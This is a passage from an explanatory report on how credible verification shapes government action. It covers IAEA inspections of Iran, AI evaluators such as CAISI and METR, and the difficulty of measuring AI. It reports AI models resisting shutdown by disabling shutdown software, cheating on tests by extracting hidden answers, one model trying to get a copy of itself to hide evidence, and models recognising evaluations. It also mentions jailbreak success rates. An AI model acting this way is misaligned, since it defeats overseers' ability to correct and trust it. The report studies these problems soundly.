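These charges are weak evidence that the findings were wrong. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and Iran had not given an explanation they considered credible. Iran's stronger complaint is that even a technically accurate report can help someone who is looking for a reason to attack. The agency could have stated more prominently what it had not found, but it could hardly have withheld the finding without becoming a body that suppresses warnings to prevent a war.

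Since then Iran and the agency have failed to agree on how inspections should resume:

- On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.
- On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Later that month UN sanctions on Iran came back into force.
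- On 20 November the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.
- On 28 February 2026 a second war began, and further strikes hit nuclear sites.
- In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* is the source for the last of these steps and also describes the agency's report of 13 November 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but have had no access to Iran's other facilities. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material.

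The agency's most important figure is now well over a year old. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% applies only as of 13 June 2025. That uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. Nobody outside Iran can now measure how much survived the bombing or where it is. Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the bombing started.

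Some reports have confused these problems with older ones. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* says the 440 kg of enriched uranium had gone unverified for more than five years, but the agency had been measuring the uranium until the war. The questions about undeclared sites were the ones that old.

In mid-November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The Arabic newspaper also reported that Grossi had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the facilities. That is mildly reassuring, but a government could hide uranium without rebuilding anything.

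Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than a refusal would normally be, because Iran also has an innocent reason to refuse. Inspectors would establish where the remaining uranium is, and a hostile government that learned the location could bomb it. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but it cannot give an assurance about material it has not seen. Governments that already feared an Iranian bomb will treat the missing assurance as a warning.

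### What separated action from rejection

| | Cost of acting on the finding | Independent corroboration | What governments had agreed beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Low for China's government, which had already banned the gas | Separate monitoring teams and a campaign group | A production ban and a procedure for breaches | Emissions fell, though China disputed the scale |
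| Methane alerts | Often low, since companies can sell the gas | Often several satellites | A collective target, with no duty to reply | Most alerts went unanswered |
| Iraq | High for the United States, which was ready to invade | Two inspectorates, but American intelligence disagreed | "Serious consequences" for Iraq, without saying who would decide | The United States invaded |
| Iran | High for Iran, which fears further attacks | Little, since nobody else has access | Referral to the Security Council and, until October 2025, a way to restore sanctions | Sanctions returned but most inspections did not |

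Governments are more likely to reject a finding when the stakes are high, but low stakes are evidently not enough to make them act. Acting on a methane alert would require much less of a government than acting on the inspectors' reports would have required of the United States in 2003, yet most alerts get no answer. The comparison with CFC-11 suggests that governments are more likely to act when a rule already exists. In both cases outsiders detected a gas and traced it to its source, but only CFC-11 was illegal almost everywhere. The number of emitters may also matter, because campaigners and diplomats could concentrate on one country over CFC-11, whereas the methane comes from thousands of sites.

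Corroboration helps most when the sources are independent and the government using the finding has no source of its own that it trusts more. Rigby's team confirmed the first CFC-11 finding using different stations. On Iraq, by contrast, American officials trusted their own intelligence more than they trusted the inspectors, even though some of it came from informants who were lying.

Governments can find it harder to ignore a finding if they have already agreed on its consequences. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party to the deal could restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the deal. Russia and China rejected the move but could not block it. The Security Council has no such arrangement for the 2026 referral. When it met in late October, Russia and China voted against putting Iran on the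 agenda, according to Yeni Şafak. They lost because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, but either country could veto new sanctions.

But the return of sanctions did not bring the inspectors back, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement less than two months later. A fixed consequence can make other governments act, but once they have acted, the accused state may have less to gain by cooperating.

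All these comparisons are rough, since the four cases differ in many ways at once and are famous partly because they ended so well or so badly.

### Disbelieved or ignored

A government that fails to act on a finding may not believe it, or may believe it but have other priorities. Its later actions can sometimes show which. American forces kept searching for Iraqi weapons long after the inspectors had left, which suggests that the US government really did disbelieve the inspectors. A company that does not respond to a methane alert has given no sign that it doubts the satellite data.

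Disbelief and inaction need different remedies. A body that governments disbelieve can improve its access, let rivals check its work or show that it has found violations before. The methane alerts need someone with a duty to answer them and a penalty for leaving a leak unrepaired, and sharper satellite images would do little to get leaks fixed.

Governments dispute different parts of the Iranian case. Russia and China voted against the finding of non-compliance, but their main dispute with Western governments is over what should follow from it. Iran denies seeking a bomb, but its officials confirm that inspectors are shut out, so a government can believe everything in the November report and still not know where the uranium is.

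## Who evaluates AI systems for governments, and how independent are they?

People who test AI systems usually have no treaty or law giving them access, so they need permission from the company that built a model to examine it before its release or with its safeguards switched off. Even a treaty does not guarantee access. Nuclear inspectors work under one, and Iran has still kept them out of most of its sites.

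An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test systems they neither built nor sell. Some, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are part of their governments. METR is an American non-profit that measures what advanced models can do on their own, and Fangcun AI is a safety group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

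| | Who pays | Who controls it | How it gets to test a model | Who can hold back a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Ministers | Voluntary agreements with companies, or public models | The institute, its ministry, and companies that shared secrets with it |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | The commerce secretary | Voluntary agreements with companies, or public models | The centre, its department, and companies that shared secrets with it |
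| METR | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies | Its own board | Companies' consent, or public models | METR and, in at least one case, the company |
| Fangcun AI | Not DeepSeek, whose model it tested | Its own members, by its own account | The same public connection that customers use | Fangcun, as far as is known |

### Government institutes

Neither national institute depends on fees from the companies it tests. But each answers to one government, which is also the main user of its findings, so neither is an independent measurement body in the sense used here. This matters a good deal when officials in Beijing, or in a country choosing between American and Chinese products, read an American report on a Chinese model, though it hardly matters when British ministers read a British report on an American model.

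Ministers have used their control over both institutes. In February 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also removed "Safety" from the American institute's name. He told the institute to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No statute protected either institute's remit at the time.

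The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but British and American officials mostly have to ask. A company that has shared confidential information expects some say over what officials publish. When the British institute released results for five leading models in May 2024, it labelled them by colour instead of name, so readers could learn that some models were easy to misuse but not which companies had made them.

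### METR's terms

METR discloses more than most evaluators about its ties to AI companies. It takes no payment from the companies or their employees, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a disclosure in which METR says that this partly free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees.

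METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website. Readers therefore know to be careful, but they do not know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

Some of these ties would be hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. People in the field can also change employers quickly. By November, when Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, one of the writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project had joined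 OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps oversee both companies.

### An American centre tests Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The plan also asked it to assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. CAISI described this mandate in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government, so it compares the products of companies it works with against those of their foreign rivals, to answer questions framed by the US government.

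That first evaluation found DeepSeek's models weaker than the best American ones and much easier to misuse. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

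Later evaluations had similar results. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the American leaders. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and again found it the most capable Chinese model so far. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

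DeepSeek's own technical report had rated the model roughly level with its American rivals. Both comparisons can be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. CAISI states that it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have waited for the results and then picked the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. The World Bank team that altered China's rank had no such safeguard. But committing in advance does not prevent an evaluator from choosing tests that favour American models, and an evaluator that always uses such tests will find a lag every time.

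Outsiders can check some of this. DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI also published details of how it ran the tests, including how much text the model could use on each attempt. Its tests of AI agents used Inspect, free software from the British institute. A Chinese laboratory could repeat those tests without permission. The research group Epoch AI had separately estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, which makes the size of the lag plausible, though Epoch, like CAISI, is American.

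The earlier reasoning about biased reporters suggests that a sceptical government should fully believe CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model did well in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, because CAISI has no obvious motive to praise DeepSeek. CAISI's findings about the model's weaknesses and dangers are harder to interpret, because both suit an American interest by giving customers a reason to buy American models instead.

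### Whether other governments used the reports

Britain has come closest. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI, 2026), a joint test of a newer Moonshot model. One of its benchmarks measured how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

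Britain's name on the report makes it harder to dismiss as American advocacy, but Britain is a close ally of the United States, and a sceptic in Beijing would expect the two governments to have similar biases. The report also does not name the American models, perhaps for a good reason such as a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot repeat that half of the comparison.

There is little public evidence that any other government has based a decision on CAISI's reports. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly over data protection or security, before CAISI published its first evaluation that September.

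### The international network

The national institutes try to agree on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which the United States founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

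The new name omits "safety", which both national institutes had already dropped from their own names. The change probably made it easier to keep the United States involved, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it.

Members have tested models together at least three times. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a small pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Singapore then led a test of two other open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards varied between languages and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Automatic graders also disagreed with human reviewers often enough that members recommended keeping people involved. In 2025 a third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The results depended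 on settings such as how many attempts an agent got and how much text it could produce.

These exercises were mainly about methods, and gave no government a finding on whether a particular product was safe. But they showed that two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results because of choices that neither would normally think worth reporting.

After San Diego, the network published its points of agreement and open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should say in advance what they are testing for, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, state their uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside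 it.

The British and American governments presented this list very differently. The British text is about building trust through shared methods. NIST announced on 13 February 2026 that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also said that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science. Most national delegations pursue their country's interests, but people can now quote NIST to portray the network's methods as American policy.

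### The July 2026 guidance

The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators and covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreeing on methods should make evaluations easier to compare.

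*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and check that the chosen test measures it. They then write down the procedure, run the test and look for errors.

According to the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always grade answers by the same criteria, but need not always give every model the same instructions. When the aim is to find out the most a model can do, an instruction that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. Evaluators therefore have to experiment with each model to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. The guidance recommends that evaluators record every change they make and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the test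 was fair.

The document does not cover tests of AI agents, adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, or the interpretation of results. Many of these omissions are sensible in a first document, and it refers readers to other guidance on agents. But the omitted topics include most of what governments were arguing about in 2026, when the incidents that alarmed them involved agents. Omitting interpretation also matters, because the two sides in the Lop Nur dispute shared the data and disagreed about what it meant.

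The guidance also includes no way to check whether anyone follows it. To stay on the OPCW's list, chemical weapons laboratories must regularly pass tests on samples with undisclosed contents, whereas an AI evaluator only has to say that it has adopted the network's document. The network's members plan to work on AI agents next.

### Companies promise to let evaluators in

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluations by outsiders. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that it would host evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, with access similar to that of Anthropic employees. NPR describes this as the first arrangement of its kind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he was interested in doing the same.

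Embedded evaluators can see things that outside evaluators with two weeks' access cannot, such as how a company responds to a bad result. But they also work every day with the people they are judging. Accenture has an additional conflict of interest because it has a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. The press releases about the new arrangement did not mention that relationship. The World Bank had a similar conflict when it sold advice to Saudi Arabia while ranking it.

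On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Because the accord is voluntary, each company can choose its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat used to. Unlike those plants, the companies have no legal duty to hire one.

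### Holding back to keep access

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. "So what are you avoiding saying?" she asked (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR similarly told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

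Both statements are about incentives. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Saurous gave an example of an evaluator suppressing a finding, though such a case would be hard to discover. Evaluators have at least some reason to resist these incentives, because their reports are of little use to anyone, including the companies, once people think the evaluators are too lenient.

Lack of time is a simpler problem and is better documented. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio cut back its plans and then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former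 OpenAI employee, says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

This invented example compares the effects of haste and silence. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault. A 20-day evaluation finds 80% of these faults, a four-day evaluation finds 30%, and neither gives false positives.

| Evaluation of 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty | Faults reported | Models passed | Faulty models among those passed |
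|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| Four days | 30 | 970 | 70 (7.2%) |
| Four days, and the evaluator keeps quiet about a third of the faults it finds | 20 | 980 | 80 (8.2%) |

Rushed testing damages these figures more than omissions do. However, readers can allow for haste if the evaluator states how many days it had, as SecureBio did, while outsiders cannot tell what an evaluator chose to leave out. Neither problem weakens a warning. Governments have good reason to believe an evaluator that reports a serious fault despite depending on the company's goodwill.

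### Proposed remedies

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. They included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The signatories want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several groups and give them as much access as its own safety staff have.

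Giving several groups access makes it riskier for any one evaluator to omit a fault, because another may report it. This works less well if they all fear losing access to the same company. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a favorable rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

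An evaluator can also avoid the problem by not asking for access. Fangcun tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through the public connection that customers use, with no money, free computing or special access from the company. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned of an imminent shutdown, but in 2% when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group unusual. American officials would not expect a Beijing group to be biased against DeepSeek, so they have more reason to believe the group's criticisms than Chinese officials have to believe CAISI's.

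The drawback of having only public access is that outsiders can't test a model until customers already have it. If the model is closed, they also can't switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Evaluators can do almost anything with an open-weight model, but nobody can recall it once its weights are released.

### California's laws and the November report

Legislation could give evaluators the bargaining power they lack. NPR reported around the start of October that no law yet required outside evaluations and the EU's AI Act only recommended them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own precautions and the state checks what they claim. The law has inspired similar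 ones in New York and Illinois.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains:

- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. Nor may they assign someone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the same company in the previous 12 months.
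- SB 813 creates a voluntary official credential for "independent verification organisations".

Neither law requires a company to have an audit, though an audit may reduce its legal liability. The registration rules apply only to audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law, so they may not cover an evaluator like METR, which measures what a model can do.

Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines and set up a group of four experts to recommend stronger measures. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had argued for years that governments should license private regulators for AI. The state published the group's report in mid-November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals, which are that the state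 should set baseline standards and that companies should have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

Several parts of California's proposal address the pressure on evaluators. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. Auditors would have to be given sufficient access and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, as Gujarat's reformed system did.

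California's report proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees, which suggests that companies would still pay their auditors directly, unlike the plants in Gujarat's reform. Duflo and colleagues doubted that assigning auditors to companies would work on its own, but California would at least combine it with licences that auditors could lose.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both may be right, since a strict rule can improve testing at the worst companies while making better companies less cooperative.

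The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention auditors.

### Decisions that used an evaluation

The clearest documented cases of evaluators' findings being used involve companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them could, in some circumstances, have taken over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic described similar work with both institutes, which found ways around its safeguards, and it redesigned part of them as a result. The companies wanted to know about these faults and could fix them at little cost. These cases therefore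 show that the companies believed the evaluators, but not that an evaluation would stop a profitable release.

In the United States, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement (NIST). CAISI's tests could therefore affect which models the government buys, though the agreement does not show that they have.

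In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. It also cited a stronger claim by an American AI developer, that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST's narrower finding is the better evidence because the developer competes with Zhipu. The committees had opened their investigation in April because they already believed that Chinese AI was following the path of Huawei's telecoms equipment. On the ladder of uptake, their use of NIST's finding counts as a citation that supported a view they already held.

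Incidents seem to have moved governments more than evaluations did. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites as background apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Nearly 30 countries have since backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. They have not yet said what they would do if an evaluator reported that a model was unsafe.

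## What makes AI systems hard to measure credibly?

An evaluator with full access to a model and no ties to its developer would still struggle to produce results that rival governments accept. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and laboratories that investigate chemical weapons can test for a known chemical, but the abilities that AI evaluators want to measure, such as reasoning or hacking, have no agreed unit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft American guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

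### Abilities without a unit

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models.

One of their examples is GSM8K, a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer school word problems, and software marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and the marking detects it. A model may reason well but lose the mark for a wrongly formatted answer, or it may get the mark because it memorised the problem during training.

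*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how researchers can check what a test measures by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If scores on a mathematics test correlated as strongly with scores on a history test as with those on other mathematics tests, the test would probably be measuring something more general, such as model size.

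In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Metrology institutes, by contrast, cannot compare their results without stating an uncertainty.

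Experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately, and the review covers nothing published after 2024, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. For governments, the contested definitions are probably the worst problem. They were common in tests of whether models behave as intended, which often measure qualities such as "harmlessness". American and Chinese officials disagree about which political statements are harmful, so they could agree on what a model said and still disagree about its score.

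### One model, three time horizons

Even when evaluators agree on what to measure, the result can depend on how they score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

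GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
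|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on five, and of the other five it solves three and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three out of five) if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule puts tasks of this length beyond the model's 50% time horizon.

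The confidence intervals account for chance in the data once the evaluator has picked a rule, but not for the choice of rule. That is why 71 hours lies well outside the first interval. A government that saw only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval would greatly underestimate how uncertain the result was.

The right rule depends on the question being asked. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do a programmer's job within the rules. A government worried about hacking might care more about the cheating itself, since finding hidden files is a useful skill for an attacker. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using different wording might have obtained a fourth number. Under the international network's guidance, evaluators should record every change to their instructions. Those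 records would help outsiders find the cause of such a difference, but not decide which result to use.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own measurements.

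### Mistakes and leaks

The answer key used in an AI evaluation may be wrong, whereas the organisers of a proficiency test for chemical laboratories usually know what is in the sample.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model writes a fix for each fault, and automatic tests are used to determine whether it works. Three engineers had checked every problem before publication. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One test, for example, rejected any solution that did not contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions.

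Those flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so a government that saw it level off might have thought AI progress was slowing when models were approaching the limit of a faulty test.

The problems had also leaked into training data. They come from public websites, so developers can easily include them by accident. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could sometimes reproduce the original fix or the problem's exact wording. Google's model did so when given only a problem's reference number.

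OpenAI may have had a motive to discredit the test, because an Anthropic model held the record. But OpenAI was criticising its own benchmark, and it published examples from its own model that outsiders can check.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The company estimates that about 30% are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the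 ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records.

Keeping a test private protects it from leaks but not from mistakes. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it keeps mostly secret, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions. Every model's score went up, but the ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

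This suggests that errors in a test matter more for some uses than for others. Comparisons between models may still hold, because every model faces the same faulty questions. A rule that applied to models scoring above 70% would be unreliable, because correcting the answer key could push a model over the threshold without any change to the model itself. Leaked answers can distort comparisons too, since some models may have seen more of them than others.

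### Tests that run out

An AI test may be useful for only a year or two, whereas a good set of scales can weigh plutonium for decades. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that limit, and the confidence interval of the third extended past it. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR needs to know how long they take skilled people.

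FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, shows how quickly a test can approach its limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of tests in 2025, reports a record of 13%, or six of 48 problems. The model that set the record solved six again on a second attempt, but not the same six, and it led a Google model by only one problem. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected version of the test. Part of that rise came from the corrections, but most of it must reflect better models.

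When models already score close to the maximum on a test, it can still show that a new model is at least as capable as earlier ones, but it can no longer show what the model is unable to do. Governments often want evidence of such limits, because the easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it fails at dangerous tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike uranium, might behave differently when it is being inspected. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because artificial test scenarios often look unlike real work.

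In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People in the study scored 0.92.

Later measurements recorded how often models mentioned being tested without being asked. When the British evaluator Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 58% of scenarios, compared with 22% for an earlier Anthropic model. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without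 much more work. These figures cover only what models write, so they probably miss some cases in which a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 2.8% of all tests. If a new version recognises 95%, they will observe misbehaviour in about 1.5%. The model would appear almost twice as safe, although its behaviour in real use had not changed.

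METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had once tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was still crude enough to catch. But it warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Without deep access to the company's internal systems, outsiders could not tell whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

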